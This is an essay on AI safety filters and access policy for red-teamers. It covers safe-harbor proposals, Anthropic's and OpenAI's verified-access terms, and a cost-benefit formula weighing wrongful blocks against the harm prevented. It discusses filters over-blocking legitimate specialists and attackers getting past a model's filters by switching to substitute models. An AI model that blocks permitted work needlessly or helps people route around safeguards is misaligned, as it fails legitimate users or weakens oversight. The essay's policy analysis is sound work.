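People who test AI models for dangerous behaviour have to ask for dangerous things, so they look like attackers to a filter. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that companies' terms of service and account suspensions were discouraging this research. They proposed that companies promise not to sue people or close their accounts for good-faith testing that follows accepted rules for disclosing findings. Independent bodies such as universities could vouch for researchers, to keep companies from choosing only friendly testers.

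The second promise matters more in practice. Copyright law does not control account closures, as the Copyright Office noted when researchers lost their bid for an exemption. Only the companies can protect researchers from closures, through their contracts.

Anthropic invites outsiders to report ways around Fable 5's cyber filters through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and its verification programme covers independent researchers who disclose flaws responsibly. But Anthropic decides who joins the programme, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A researcher who wants to publish findings that embarrass the company therefore still depends on its goodwill.

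OpenAI's terms for approved access require the customer to cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims if anyone uses the access credentials in violation of the programme's rules, and the usual limits on liability do not apply. Under this wording, a small testing firm might have to pay for what a thief did with a stolen login. A large company can insure against that more easily.

Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. Some evaluators therefore refused to send Fable 5 their private test questions, because a test loses its value once the developer could have seen it.

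### What a blocked attacker loses

In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 with its filters on made no progress on tasks that simulated cyberattacks. The testers did not try to evade the filters, so the result applies to attackers who ask openly. These attackers can't use Fable 5 for the attack but can still turn to something else.

There are good alternatives to Anthropic's models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) reports that a company in Prague used a much smaller and cheaper model, with better software for steering it, to reproduce the few security abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model that outsiders could verify. Another group matched Fable 5's performance by combining several cheaper models. Stan's *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (2026) describes a letter in which about 100 security leaders argued that the government's order disarmed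 defenders by taking Fable 5 away, while GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, filled the gap.

A skilled attacker therefore loses some time and gets somewhat worse results, while an unskilled one loses more because someone has to build that steering software, although it can be shared like any other program. Lawful specialists could use the same substitutes, but their employers may forbid Chinese models, and few people will rebuild their tools to get around a filter that stops them several times a day.

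A filter is worth having if

reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm > wrongful blocks × cost of each

Suppose a company's filter wrongly blocks ten million requests a month and each block costs the user $5 of time, for a total of $50 million. To break even, a filter that guards against a $1 trillion biological disaster must cut the monthly risk of that disaster by 0.005 percentage points, while one that guards against a $1 billion cyberattack must cut the monthly risk by 5 percentage points.

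A filter is even harder to justify when attackers can switch to other models. If nine in ten of the attackers it stops would succeed with another model, it prevents only a tenth of the attacks it blocks, and the figure for cyberattacks rises to 50 percentage points. Anthropic's assessments suggest that Fable 5 could give someone making a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere, so the discount for substitution should be much smaller in biology. Strict filters are therefore easier to defend in biology than in security, at least until an open model can offer the same help. The security calculation also leaves out the many smaller crimes that a filter hinders, which together could do substantial harm.

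Verified access reduces the number of wrongful blocks, because specialists who pass are no longer wrongly blocked. It also makes each approved account worth stealing. OpenAI requires a physical security key, which makes theft harder but is inconvenient for a freelancer who loses it.
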